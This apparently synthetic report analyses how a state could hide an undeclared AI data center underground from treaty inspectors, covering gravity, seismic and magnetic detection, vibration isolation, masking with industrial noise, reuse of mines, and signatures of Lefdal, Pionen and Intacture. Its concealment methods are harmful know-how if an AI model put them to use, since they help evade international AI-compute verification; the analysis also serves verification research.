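# Concealing underground data centers from geophysical detection by depth, vibration isolation, industrial noise and reuse of mines

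## How buried facilities are detected and what a concealer can change

An underground data center is a computing facility in a mine, a bunker or a hall excavated for the purpose, beneath rock or soil that engineers call the overburden. Companies openly run and advertise such sites. A state that planned to break an agreement limiting AI that it had joined might want one because satellites cannot photograph a server hall under a mountain.

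Someone who suspects such a site can still measure its physical effects from outside. Air is less dense than the rock it replaced, so gravity is very slightly weaker above an excavated room. Pumps and fans shake the ground, and electrical machinery gives off magnetic fields. Measurable effects like these are called signatures, and geophysical detection means noticing a facility through its signatures. In this report, the concealer is the party hiding an undeclared data center, and the inspector is the party looking for it, either under a treaty right or with its own intelligence services.

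### Why an agreement needs a search, and for what size

States may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot check that rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from that problem and divides verification into checks on declared computing, where inspectors confirm that the machines did what their owners claim, and checks on undeclared computing, which include confirming that nobody has a hidden data center. Verifiers are told where the declared sites are but have to search for any hidden ones.

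Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing such agreements and concluded that this search would fail first as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. They judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a more optimistic estimate. It says intelligence services can probably locate a data center of around 10,000, but that detection is unclear at 1,000 and may become quite difficult below 100. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tabulation, the draft would begin monitoring at 16 H100s.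 It closes most of that gap by having states declare their chips and gather them in monitored facilities, so a search would have to find only what a state had held back.

The figure of 10,000 is less certain than it looks because it rests on one open analysis of satellite images. The classifier in that analysis detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. From overhead, a data center differs from other large buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. An underground site may have no building on the surface, but it still produces heat, which the concealer has to deal with separately.

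Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make a reasonable case for tracking chips rather than relying on a search for data centers, partly because distributed training lets several distant sites work on one model. They give the example of 100,000 H100s split into 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, and they think a state could probably hide each site. But chip tracking doesn't cover chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of some 20 million chips produced, on the order of a million can't be traced to an owner by outsiders. That is a rough upper limit on how many chips could be underground when an agreement starts.

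### How much computing a megawatt supports

A treaty would count chips, but a data center's effects on the surrounding rock and on sensors depend on its power draw, and power per chip has changed a good deal. Using Nvidia's datasheet for its H100 servers, Scher and Thiergart estimated that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network switches, so the 130 MW estimate is reasonably accurate for that generation.

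Newer hardware can do much more computing with the same electricity supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, updated its pages on two Norwegian sites in August 2026. *CoreWeave Norway* describes an operating facility with an estimated 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW. *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW by the end of 2026, at a site where Epoch AI believed no building was yet running. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

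| Basis | H100-equivalents | Power | Per megawatt | On 6 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers (Scher and Thiergart) | 100,000 | about 130 MW | about 770 | about 4,600 |
| CoreWeave, operating (Epoch AI) | 51,000 | 42 MW | about 1,200 | about 7,300 |
| Narvik, projected (Epoch AI) | 265,000 | 92 MW | about 2,900 | about 17,000 |

Epoch AI's megawatt figures cover computing equipment but not cooling, so a whole facility needs somewhat more power. Even so, a satellite threshold of 10 MW, which corresponded to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents when the chips were H100s, corresponds to nearly 29,000 at the Narvik ratio. But if an agreement keeps new chips out of hidden sites, the concealer will have only the chips it started with, which won't become more energy-efficient.

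The 6 MW column is based on Intacture, a commercial data center inside a mine, for which published figures give 6 MW and 63,000 m³ of excavated rock. The estimates that follow use a hypothetical site of that size at depths of 100, 300 and 1,000 m as their reference. Filled with H100s, the site would be one of Scher and Thiergart's 20 fragments, but with the newest chips it would be well above the 10,000 mark on its own.

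### Looking for the cavity, looking for the operation

An inspector can look for the underground cavity or for what runs inside it. Gravity measurements, active seismic imaging and electrical methods detect the cavity, so in principle they would work even on an empty tunnel. Gravity instruments detect the missing mass. In active seismic imaging, a crew sends waves into the ground from explosions or vibrating machines and records the reflections from structures at depth. Electrical methods rely on the difference in conductivity between a void and the rock around it.

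Vibration sensing and passive magnetic sensing detect a facility only while it is running. Geophones, the standard ground-vibration sensors in oil exploration and earthquake monitoring, pick up pumps, fans and generators through the rock. Magnetic coils detect fields from rotating electrical machinery and the mains supply.

The most convenient public comparison dates from 1999, when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, surveyed the options for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall et al., 1999) condenses the results into a scorecard. The main entries for a data center follow.

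| Method | What it responds to | Range given in 1999 | Outlook given in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophones | Running machinery | Up to 1 km | Promising |
| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Running electrical machinery | About 1 km | Uncertain |
| Power-line sensing | Current and voltage in the supply | About 100 m | Promising |
| Seismic imaging | Size and shape of the cavity | About 100 m | Uncertain |
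| Gravity gradiometry | Size and shape of the cavity | About 100 m | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size and shape of the cavity | None; sensors go on the ground above | Not promising |
| Satellite and aerial imagery | Entrances, surface changes | Aircraft or orbit | Promising |

(Gravity gradiometry measures how quickly gravity changes from place to place, which picks out small nearby features better than gravity itself does.)

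By these figures, methods that need a running facility reach about ten times as far as methods that find the cavity. At the reference site, the cavity would be at the limit of detection at a depth of 100 m and undetectable at 300 m, even with the instrument directly overhead. A good geophone might still register the machinery at 300 m and perhaps, barely, at 1,000 m. However, these are round figures from expert judgment, and the group was not considering a 63,000 m³ hall; its worked example for gradiometry was a tunnel of 5 m radius. A larger void can be detected from farther away, but how much farther would have to be calculated.

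The scorecard also predates a quarter-century of instrument development. Happer and colleagues already knew of gradiometers in development that might resolve 0.1 eotvos (the unit of gravity gradient), compared with 0.5 to 1 for the instruments then flying. Better sensors have not clearly produced a working search capability. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, an undated project page, says detection of clandestine structures currently relies on "random tips and human intelligence" and presents combining seismic and gravity data as future research.

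Geophysical sensors are poorly suited to searching large areas, partly because each one covers so little ground. If depth is ignored, a fixed sensor with a 1 km range covers about 3 km² of surface, so covering a 10,000 km² province would take more than 3,000 of them. With a 100 m range, it would take more than 300,000. An aircraft carrying a gradiometer does better, but it would have to fly about 50,000 km in lines no more than 200 m apart, and whoever controls the territory may refuse it entry. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore class geophysical sensing as a tool for confirming a suspicion, since the sensors must be near a site that other evidence has already pointed to.

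### Finding a site and establishing what it is

The best-documented test of detecting buried facilities is the search for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone. From 1974 the South Korean and US armies looked for them with drilling rigs, seismic listening, electromagnetic sounding between boreholes and aerial photography. By 1990 they had found four, though defectors indicated that about a dozen existed by the 1970s. Happer and colleagues attribute the finds mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and say geophysics mostly helped pinpoint tunnels whose rough position was already known. They add that underground structures are very hard to find even with access on the ground, especially below about 30 m.

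The purpose of a tunnel under that border is clear from its location, but an inspector who finds a void or a hum in the interior of a large country still has to work out what the facility is for. The 1999 study calls this second difficulty characterization and separates it from detection. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from anything else underground. An inspector cannot tell a server hall from a warehouse of the same volume from a gravity survey. Vibration carries more information, because many machines have recognizable frequency patterns, but the pattern of a ventilation fan shows only that there is a fan, and mines, road tunnels, pumping stations and military bunkers also have fans.

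Teague and colleagues found the same problem under water. Transformers hum at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 Hz depending on the country, and so does every other installation on an alternating-current supply. They conclude that detecting the tone identifies very little, and that an inspector would also need its harmonics, evidence that the source is stationary, and knowledge that nothing has been declared at that location.

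Challenge inspections, which are visits on demand to a suspected site, deserve more weight than they usually get. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include them. An inspector with the right to make such visits does not have to prove from the surface that a site contains AI chips. Detecting steady machinery under a hill where the host has declared nothing is enough reason to request access. Without that right, inspectors would have to identify the site using sensors alone, and on present evidence they cannot.

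### What a concealer can change

Whether an instrument registers a facility depends on how strong the source is, how much of its output couples into the rock, how much the path to the sensor takes away, and how much background noise the sensor sits in. For vibration, Happer and colleagues put most of this into one approximate formula for the speed of ground motion A at a sensor:

A ≈ 2.5 µm/s × (100 m / R) × √(εP / 1 W) × e^(−αR/c)

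P is the machine's acoustic power in watts, and ε is the fraction that enters the ground. R is the distance, c is the speed of sound in the rock, and α is an attenuation coefficient that depends on frequency. Background noise, which is not in the formula, sets the level that A has to exceed.

A machine that puts one watt of vibration into the rock moves the ground at 2.5 µm/s at 100 m and 0.25 µm/s at 1,000 m, before accounting for absorption, which weakens the signal exponentially with distance. In the useful band, between 10 and 100 Hz, natural noise ranges from about 0.0001 to 0.01 µm/s per one-hertz band, and a geophone's own electronics add about 0.003 µm/s. If the rock absorbed nothing, a steady one-watt tone would still be about 25 times the noise at a loud natural site a kilometer away. Rock does absorb vibration, however, and nobody can say offhand whether a 6 MW data center couples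 a watt into the ground or a hundredth of that. The 1999 study left the coupling problem out of its scope. It expected the strongest signal to come from construction, when tunnel boring machines running at megawatt power press hard against the rock face, and much weaker signals to come from the fans and elevators of a finished site.

Source strength is the hardest term for a concealer to reduce, because it is tied to the computing. The concealer can split the work among smaller sites, but then has more sites to hide. Vibration isolation, which means mounting machines on springs or similar supports, reduces the coupling. Because amplitude is proportional to the square root of the transmitted power, cutting that power a hundredfold reduces ground motion only tenfold. Isolation also does not change the missing mass.

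Depth lengthens the path between source and sensor, which weakens every signature, but at different rates. Vibration from a compact source falls in inverse proportion to distance, and the ground also absorbs some of it, especially at high frequencies. The magnetic field of a simple source falls with the cube of distance, but the ground absorbs very little of it at these low frequencies. The gravity anomaly of a compact void falls with the square of distance, and its gradient with the cube.

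Masking means siting the facility near other activity that produces similar or stronger signatures, which raises the background without reducing the data center's own signatures. North Korea used a crude version when it timed nearby artillery practice to cover blasting in its tunnels. Masking also makes identification harder, because an inspector who detects machinery near a cement works can plausibly attribute it to the works.

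A concealer who reuses a mine or bunker avoids much of the tunneling, which is the loudest phase of the project. The cavity is old and often on public maps, so an inspector learns nothing new by detecting it. The inspector still has to establish whether someone has installed machinery there, and the useful evidence is a change from an earlier record or activity that the mine's declared use does not explain.

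## What working data centers in mines and bunkers give off

The strength of a hidden data center's signatures would depend on how much power it draws, how much rock its builders removed and which machines they installed. Firms that run underground data centers publish many of these details to attract customers. Lefdal in Norway is a very large former mine, Pionen in Stockholm is a small Cold War bunker, and Intacture in northern Italy occupies new tunnels inside a working mine.

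### Lefdal

Lefdal Mine Datacenter opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway. It has 75 halls and up to 120,000 m² of floor space, most of it still empty. Oladimeji (2026), in *3i Infrastructure Buys Majority Stake in Norway’s Lefdal Mine Datacenter*, gives the buyer's figures of 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW contracted and under construction, all on one of the mine's six levels. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025) puts the capacity in use at 80 MW, but this equals the sum of the buyer's two figures, so it probably includes halls that are not yet running. Only the 37 MW in operation can be causing vibration in the rock today, and the real load may be lower because customers rarely use all the capacity they rent.

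The thickness of the overburden is less certain. Datacenter Forum's *Norwegian supercomputer Olivia inaugurated at Lefdal Mine Datacenter* (2025) puts the site 60 m below ground and 700 m inside the mountain, while BeBeez puts it 60 m below sea level. If BeBeez is right, the cover is 60 m plus the mountain's height above the fjord at that point, so 60 m is best read as a minimum. The 700 m is the horizontal distance from the entrance, not the thickness of rock above the halls.

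Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer, shows how little power a militarily or scientifically useful machine can need. It has 304 Nvidia GH200 chips, of the same generation as the H100, and BeBeez reports that it uses 219 kW. That figure is its benchmark speed divided by its measured efficiency, so it probably excludes storage and other equipment that was idle during the benchmark. Olivia would exceed the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s many times over, but it accounts for only about 0.6% of the Lefdal mine's operating capacity, so an inspector measuring the whole mine from outside could not tell whether it was switched on.

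Lefdal has been connected to the regional 132 kV grid since April 2023, with two supplies that can each be expanded to 200 MW. According to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*, pumps bring in fjord water at about 8 °C and pass it through heat exchangers to cool a separate freshwater loop that serves the halls. Each exchanger handles 7.5 MW, and the level now in use has twelve, for a total of 90 MW. The cold fjord water provides most of the cooling that chillers provide elsewhere. The operator guarantees a PUE of 1.15, meaning that the site's total energy use is 1.15 times the energy that reaches the computers.

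Nearly all the heat ends up in the fjord. Capacity reports that a salmon farm already receives it, but HPE (2025), which built Olivia, still called this a plan in November 2025. BeBeez reports that the scheme was awaiting approval and would reuse 20–25% of the heat.

Little of the site is visible from outside. Capacity describes a single way in and out, and the company told BeBeez's reporter that no local resident had complained since the opening. The lack of complaints doesn't show that the site is seismically quiet, because people begin to feel ground vibration at roughly 100 µm/s, while a good geophone can pick up a steady tone about ten thousand times weaker.

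### Pionen

Pionen is a nuclear shelter under a hill in central Stockholm that Bahnhof, a Swedish internet provider, has run as a data center since 2008. Alger (2012) interviewed the company about how it built the site in *The Art of the Data Center*. About 30 m of granite separates the server hall from a church and some eighteenth-century wooden houses. The floor area is 1,000 m², half of it for customers' servers.

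Bahnhof did not give Alger a total power figure, but he records an average of 5.7 kW per cabinet. If each cabinet takes 2.5 to 3.5 m², including its share of the aisles, 500 m² holds 140 to 200 cabinets, and their servers draw roughly 0.8 to 1.1 MW.

The old shelter was too small, so Bahnhof blasted out another 4,000 m³ of rock. This took about two and a half years, twice as long as the company had expected. Neighbors were unhappy about the dynamite, and a stone from one blast went through a parked car. Happer and colleagues' point about construction noise applies even to a project this small. Hiding a data center that needed 63,000 m³ would require removing almost sixteen times as much rock.

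Bahnhof considered drilling into the hill to use the rock for cooling, but gave up the idea because the servers would eventually have warmed the whole hill. In 2012 the site used outside air when the weather was cold enough and conventional cooling otherwise. Today, Bahnhof's *Our data centers* describes heat going into the district heating network, which warms buildings across the city through hot-water pipes. It describes the company's sites collectively, so Pionen probably has a link to the network, but this is unconfirmed. A link would matter to someone listening for the site, because server heat is usually too cool for such a network, and the heat pumps that raise its temperature contain compressors like those in chillers.

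Pionen has two Maybach diesel engines, designed for submarines, for standby power. According to Alger's interview, a ventilation shaft runs to the top of the hill and supplied breathing air for the 15 people who worked there.

### Intacture and the reference site

Intacture opened in June 2026 in the Val di Non, an Alpine valley north of Trento. It sits inside a dolomite mine that the building-materials company Tassullo still works, next to underground stores of apples, wine and cheese. Gpi's *A European First from Italy’s National Recovery Plan* (2026), a press release from one of the shareholders, gives the power as 6 MW, the volume of excavated rock as 63,000 m³ and the depth of the server rooms as about 100 m. All three figures need some care. The reference site uses the power and volume as published, with an assumed steady load, and only its depth varies.

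Intacture's 6 MW is a planned figure. l'Adige's *Predaia, data center sotterraneo da 50 milioni* reports that the first phase runs at 800 kW and can grow to 6 MW. Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Inaugurato a Predaia il primo data center in una miniera attiva* (2026), the provincial government's announcement of the opening, also gives 6 MW at full operation. Instruments placed above the mine on opening day would therefore have measured a site running at about an eighth of the reference site's power. In 2024 the province had announced a maximum of 5 MW, in *Intacture, The Natural Home of Data*. The two totals may describe the same design, because 5 MW of computing at a PUE of 1.2 draws 6 MW in total. If so, the computing estimates for a 6 MW site fall by about a sixth.

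The site's depth is ambiguous because it is on a hillside. Gpi gives 40 m as the depth of the vertical shaft between the surface offices and the server rooms, while Il Post's *In Trentino hanno messo un data center dentro una montagna* (2026) gives 40 m as the depth of the data center itself. Both this and the 100 m figure can be right if the mountain rises 100 m above the server rooms and the offices are lower down the slope. An inspector at the top of the shaft would then be about 40 m from the server rooms, and a sensor responds to its distance from the machinery, regardless of how much rock is directly overhead. Deep cover therefore provides less concealment wherever there is a shallower way in.

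The volume is the least certain of the three. Gpi describes two tunnels 170 m long, 12 m wide and 7 m high, which total at most 28,600 m³, less than half the published volume. 9colonne's *Italy's first underground mine data center opens in Trentino* mentions another tunnel already dug for expansion, and connecting passages would add some volume. But Provincia autonoma di Trento's *A Montecitorio l’ecosistema minerario che genera futuro* (2025) reported after the digging was complete that the project had moved more than 63,000 tonnes of dolomite. Solid dolomite weighs about 2.8 tonnes per cubic meter, so that is only about 22,500 m³, close to what two tunnels with arched roofs would need. The published volume and the tonnage are the same number with different units, so one of the units seems to be a mistake, but it isn't clear which. If the tonnage is correct, the reference site has 2.8 times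 Intacture's missing mass.

Some sources, including *Un data center dentro le Dolomiti* (Viana, 2026), also give a figure of 15 km of tunnels. This presumably describes the mine. It can't refer to the data center's own excavation, since 63,000 m³ spread over 15 km would leave a passage of about 4 m² in cross-section.

A bigger reason to treat 63,000 m³ as generous is that Intacture was laid out for ordinary business servers. *A Look at the World's First Data Center in an Active Mine* (Chapman, 2024) reported about 1,000 racks for 5 MW, or 5 kW each, much like Pionen. Lefdal supports liquid-cooled racks of 300 kW, so 6 MW would fit in 20 of them. A standard Lefdal hall is about 12 m high with up to 800 m² per floor, roughly 9,600 m³, and supplies 10 to 15 MW. At that density, 6 MW needs only 4,000 to 6,000 m³. Even if corridors, transformers and cooling plant tripled the volume, the cavity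 would be about a quarter the size of the reference site's. Detection distances estimated from the reference cavity are therefore too long for a purpose-built AI site. Rack density doesn't affect estimates based on machinery, since the site must remove the same 6 MW of heat either way.

Most of Intacture's connections to the outside pass through or near its shaft, which carries power, data and ventilation, according to The Plan's *Intacture, the data center inside an active mine in Val di Non*. The provincial government says the emergency generators are in buildings on the surface and mentions a medium-voltage grid line, a lower class of connection than Lefdal's. Outside air does most of the cooling. Viana reports that it usually enters below 24 °C and leaves at 30 °C, with a chiller running only in July and August. Gpi says free cooling, meaning cooling without a chiller, is available for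 about 75% of the year, which roughly agrees with Viana's account.

The table compares the three sites. Lefdal's volumes are estimates based on its floor area, assuming 4 m of height per floor for the low estimate and 12 m for the high one.

| | Lefdal | Pionen | Intacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock cover | At least 60 m | About 30 m | About 100 m; 40 m vertically from the surface offices |
| Power | 37 MW operating, 43 MW being built | About 0.8–1.1 MW (estimate) | 0.8 MW in the first phase, 6 MW planned |
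| Cavity volume | About 0.5–1.4 million m³ (estimate) | More than 4,000 m³ | 63,000 m³ published; perhaps 22,500 m³ |
| Entrances | One way in and out | Narrow entrance at the foot of the hill; ventilation shaft | Mine tunnels; vertical shaft |
| Grid connection | 132 kV, two supplies | More than one supply, voltage not given | Medium voltage |
| Heat outlet | Seawater | Outside air in 2012; perhaps district heating now | Outside air |
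| Generators | Not given | Two diesel engines | In surface buildings |
| Moving machinery | Seawater and freshwater pumps; fans in air-cooled halls | Fans, chillers | Fans, pumps, a summer chiller |

### The machines and their frequencies

The vibration comes from the equipment that cools the computer chips and supplies their electricity, since the chips themselves have no moving parts. Most of that equipment runs at speeds tied to the mains frequency. An ordinary electric motor turns slightly slower than twice the mains frequency divided by its number of magnetic poles. On Europe's 50 Hz grid, a four-pole motor therefore turns just under 25 times a second and a two-pole motor just under 50. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so each one pushes on its bearings once per turn and produces a spectral line, a narrow peak of vibration at one steady frequency. Fans and pumps add a higher tone as their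 blades or vanes pass a fixed point, at the rotation rate multiplied by the number of blades or vanes.

Even a machine in good order can produce a considerable vibrating force. Manufacturers commonly balance pump and fan rotors so that the center of mass circles the shaft's axis at no more than 6.3 mm/s. The resulting force is the rotor's mass times that speed times its angular speed. For a 200 kg rotor turning 25 times a second, this gives 200 × 0.0063 × 157, or about 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg sack, in a direction that rotates with the shaft. How much of this force reaches the rock depends on the mounting.

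The frequencies below are typical engineering values for a 50 Hz grid, not readings from the three sites. On a 60 Hz grid, the mains-driven frequencies are 20% higher.

| Machine | Main frequency | Higher tones | When it runs | Effect of direct liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pumps | Just under 25 or 50 Hz | About 120–340 Hz | All the time | Stay, often in greater numbers |
| Large fans and air handlers | About 8–25 Hz | About 50–300 Hz | All the time | Far fewer in server rooms |
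| Fans inside servers | About 80–300 Hz | About 400–2,000 Hz | All the time | Mostly disappear |
| Chillers, screw type | About 50 Hz | About 200–300 Hz | Warm weather, or all year | Often unnecessary |
| Chillers, centrifugal type | About 100–600 Hz | Above 1,000 Hz | Warm weather, or all year | Often unnecessary |
| Transformers | 100 Hz | 200 Hz, 300 Hz and up | All the time | Stay |
| Diesel generators | 12.5 and 25 Hz | About 150–200 Hz | Tests and power cuts | Stay |

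Batteries and the electronics that switch to them in a power cut add little beyond their own fans. Many modern pumps and fans have variable-speed drives that slow them when there is less heat to remove, so their spectral lines drift in frequency. A site training AI models around the clock has less reason to vary the speed than one serving office customers, so its lines are likely to be steadier and easier to pick out.

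Direct liquid cooling, in which coolant runs through metal plates attached to the chips, partly helps concealment, mainly because it removes the need for large air handlers. The site may not need chillers either, because liquid can carry heat away at a higher temperature than chilled air. Liquid cooling also eliminates thousands of small server fans, which make most of the noise a visitor hears in a data hall. But those fans are light and turn fast, so they contribute little between 10 and 100 Hz, where geophones work best. The remaining sources are pumps, which turn at just under 25 or 50 Hz, in the middle of that band, and transformers, which hum at the top of it.

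Lefdal hasn't fully switched, and its tenants use cooling methods ranging from fan walls to immersion, in which whole servers sit in a bath of coolant. Its seawater pumps have to run regardless of the method. For Intacture, 01net's *Schneider Electric e Intacture insieme per il primo data center europeo* lists both water-to-water heat exchangers and refrigerant-based air-conditioning units, so that site also uses a mixture.

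PUE gives a ceiling on how much power this machinery can use. Intacture's designers promised a PUE below 1.25. If 6 MW is the site's total draw, at least 4.8 MW reaches the computers, including their fans, and at most 1.2 MW goes to cooling, electrical losses, lighting and everything else. At Lefdal's PUE of 1.15, the ceiling for the same site would be about 0.8 MW. One watt of vibration entering the rock, enough to matter by Happer and colleagues' formula, would be slightly less than a millionth of the reference site's 1.2 MW ceiling. Well-mounted machines may transmit less than that, but PUE doesn't show how much power reaches the rock as vibration.

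A data center's vibration also grows more slowly than its power. Similar pumps that are not turning in step partly cancel each other out, so ten of them move the ground only about three times as much as one. If Intacture reaches 6 MW by adding machines like those it has now, its vibration should grow less than threefold while its power grows 7.5 times. This also limits how much splitting up a site helps to conceal it, since a part with a tenth of the pumps would still produce about a third of the ground motion.

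### What these sites leave unmeasured

None of the descriptions above includes a thermal survey, a gravity profile or a reading of ground vibration during normal operation. The closest measurements were at Pionen, where Bahnhof put instruments on the buildings overhead to detect damage during blasting and reported only that there was none. Viana's air temperatures show how warm Intacture's exhaust is, but not how visible it would be to a thermal camera. Everything said here about vibration at the reference site comes from calculation.

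Intacture would be a good site for measurements to replace some of that calculation. Its cavity will stay roughly the same while its power rises from 0.8 toward 6 MW, so repeated measurements from the same points would separate the effect of the load from that of the rock. The mine's own machinery would interfere, but the data center runs continuously and could be measured when the mine pauses. The operator already welcomes visitors and might well agree to a few geophones on the hillside.

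Even good measurements at these sites would be limited evidence about a hidden data center, because nobody built these sites to be hard to find. Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter is a large-scale data centre* (2022) promotes security and low running costs. Bahnhof modeled Pionen on James Bond sets, invites delegations in and credits the publicity with saving it a lot of money on advertising. Intacture has glass-fronted buildings on the surface and space for public events. None of these firms has a commercial reason to pay for machines quieter than its staff and neighbors require, but an operator hiding a data center would have a reason to.

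Other differences make concealment harder. These firms were free to choose sites with cold seawater, Alpine air or customers close by, all near a strong grid. Bahnhof inspected about 40 old military sites, found most of them too small, stripped or already occupied, and told Alger that it might not build in rock again after the trouble it had. A concealer restricted to remote places with good cover could have warmer air or less water, and so need more chillers and fans per megawatt. The published figures also all come from fairly shallow sites. Lefdal may have well over 60 m of rock overhead, but neither Pionen nor Intacture has close to 300 m, let alone 1,000 m.

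Rock blocks radio signals and much of an electromagnetic pulse, but not the low-frequency fields from transformers and motors, so the electromagnetic shielding that the companies advertise doesn't help with concealment. *Take a look inside Europe’s first underground mine* (Farrant, 2025) repeats their shielding claim for Intacture.

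## Depth against methods that look for the cavity

Rock does not block gravity, so depth hides a cavity from a gravity sensor only by increasing the distance between them. This makes the amount of concealment fairly easy to calculate. At 2,700 kg/m³, a typical density for granite and similar rock, excavating the reference site's 63,000 m³ removes about 170,000 tonnes of rock. Servers and cooling equipment replace only a small part of that mass.

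### How missing mass fades with distance

For a compact cavity, meaning one that is small compared with its depth, the changes in gravity and in its vertical gradient directly overhead are:

Gravity change = GΔρV / r²

Gradient change = 2GΔρV / r³

G is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units), Δρ is the difference in density between the rock and the air that replaced it, V is the cavity's volume, and r is the distance from its center to the sensor. Tripling the distance reduces the change in gravity by a factor of 9 and the change in the gradient by a factor of 27.

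Real workings are often long and thin, and the compact formula overstates their gravity effect at shallow depth. Most of the rock missing from a long tunnel is well to the side of the sensor, so it is farther away and its pull would have been mostly sideways. Above the midpoint of a level tunnel of length L at depth d, the gravity change is GΔρV / (d√(d² + L²/4)). The table compares a compact hall with a 750 m tunnel that has the same volume and Intacture's 12 m by 7 m cross-section.

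| Depth | Gravity, compact hall | Gravity, 750 m tunnel | Gradient, compact hall | Gradient, 750 m tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 113 microgals | 29 microgals | 23 eotvos | 3.1 eotvos |
| 300 m | 13 microgals | 8 microgals | 0.8 eotvos | 0.4 eotvos |
| 1,000 m | 1.1 microgals | 1.1 microgals | 0.02 eotvos | 0.02 eotvos |

A microgal is about a billionth of the Earth's normal gravity, and an eotvos is a change of a tenth of a microgal per meter. At a depth of 100 m, the tunnel layout cuts the gravity signal by about three-quarters. At 1,000 m the layout makes almost no difference, because every part of the tunnel is about equally far from the sensor.

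In 1999, Happer and colleagues put the detection limit of a stationary gravimeter at about 10 microgals, or perhaps 1 microgal with very careful use. From a moving vehicle or aircraft, the limit was about 1,000 microgals, too coarse to detect any of the cases in the table. Gradiometers are less affected by motion and could detect signals of 0.5 to 1 eotvos.

By those limits, an inspector standing above a compact hall could easily detect it at a depth of 100 m. At 300 m, detection is borderline for both instruments, and at 1,000 m the gradient is more than 20 times too weak. The hall's size therefore extends the detection range well past the 100 m on the 1999 scorecard. For an aircraft, the flying height adds to the distance. From 100 m above the ground, the gradient would be 2.8 eotvos over a compact hall 100 m deep, but under 0.4 eotvos over one 300 m deep.

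These distances are shorter for smaller cavities. With a 10-microgal reading, the reference hall would be detectable to about 340 m. Intacture would be detectable to 200 m if its true volume is 22,500 m³, and a purpose-built AI site a quarter the size of the reference site would be detectable to about 170 m.

### What newer instruments add

Quantum gradiometers measure gravity by timing the fall of clouds of very cold atoms. They drift less than mechanical instruments and have recently become small enough to use in the field. The first object one detected outdoors was a tunnel one meter below the surface, according to The Engineer's *Quantum gravity gradiometer makes first find outside lab*.

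*Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (2025), from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Wuhan, describes a more capable instrument. Its 94-liter sensor head travels in a minivan. The instrument detected a set of underground structures in a small wooded area with a signal-to-noise ratio of 57, and it measured the depth of water in a reservoir to within 0.23 m.

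In the same group's laboratory tests, the instrument had a sensitivity of 77 eotvos for one second of measurement, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the measuring time. These figures suggest that it would need more than two hours at each point to reduce the noise to 0.8 eotvos, which is the signal of the reference hall at 300 m. A signal three times the noise would take about 21 hours. A hall at 1,000 m would produce only 0.02 eotvos. The instrument's long-term stability is better than 0.5 eotvos, but that is still well above this signal, and longer averaging wouldn't help once drift sets the limit.

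So the 2025 instrument is about as sensitive as the airborne gradiometers of 1999, though it has other advantages. A very careful survey with ordinary gravimeters is still more likely to find a deep cavity, because the cavity's effect on gravity fades more slowly with distance than its effect on the gravity gradient.

### The floor set by natural rock

Even a perfect gravimeter would register every variation in the density of the ground, and many of these are larger than the signal from a deep hall. If the soil at one point is a meter thicker than nearby and 700 kg/m³ less dense than the bedrock, gravity there is about 29 microgals lower, more than twice the effect of the reference hall at 300 m. Just 4 cm of extra soil would match the effect of the hall at 1,000 m.

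Bedrock causes the same problem at greater depth. A block of granite 185 m on a side and 1% lighter than its surroundings has the same missing mass as the reference site. Gravity readings alone also can't determine how deep a source is, because a wide, shallow layer of lighter ground can produce the same pattern as a compact void far below. A deeper hall produces a wider, smoother pattern that looks more like ordinary geology. The signal falls to half its peak about 230 m to either side of a hall at a depth of 300 m, and about 770 m to either side of one at 1,000 m.

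Gradients have a slightly different weakness, which is that they are very sensitive to whatever is closest. Ten cubic meters of loose soil 3 m below the sensor, 400 kg/m³ less dense than the ground around it, changes the gradient by about 20 eotvos, compared with 0.8 eotvos for the hall at 300 m.

Survey errors add to all of this. Gravity falls by about 3 microgals for each centimeter a sensor is raised, so a 4 cm height error produces an error as large as the signal from the 300 m hall. The guide to gravity surveys from the standards body ASTM (2018) calls for an accuracy of a few microgals in engineering work and very accurate relative heights. This is hardest to achieve in mountains, where a concealer is most likely to find deep cover. A 1% error in the assumed density of a 300 m hill can change the difference between corrected readings at its foot and top by as much as 340 microgals.

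The best evidence that sensor noise isn't the main limit comes from work on nuclear test inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspectors to search a suspected site for the cavity left by an explosion. In *How useful are (quantum technology) gravity measurements for on-site inspection?*, Tuckwell, Metje and Boddice found that an instrument ten times more sensitive would not be ten times better at such a search. To have a 75% chance of being detected at a depth of 30 m, a collapsed chamber must have a radius of 8.3 m with a standard gravimeter and 7.5 m with a quantum gravimeter. The signal from a round void grows with the cube of its radius, so a tenfold improvement would have reduced the required radius to 3.9 m if instrument noise were the only limit.

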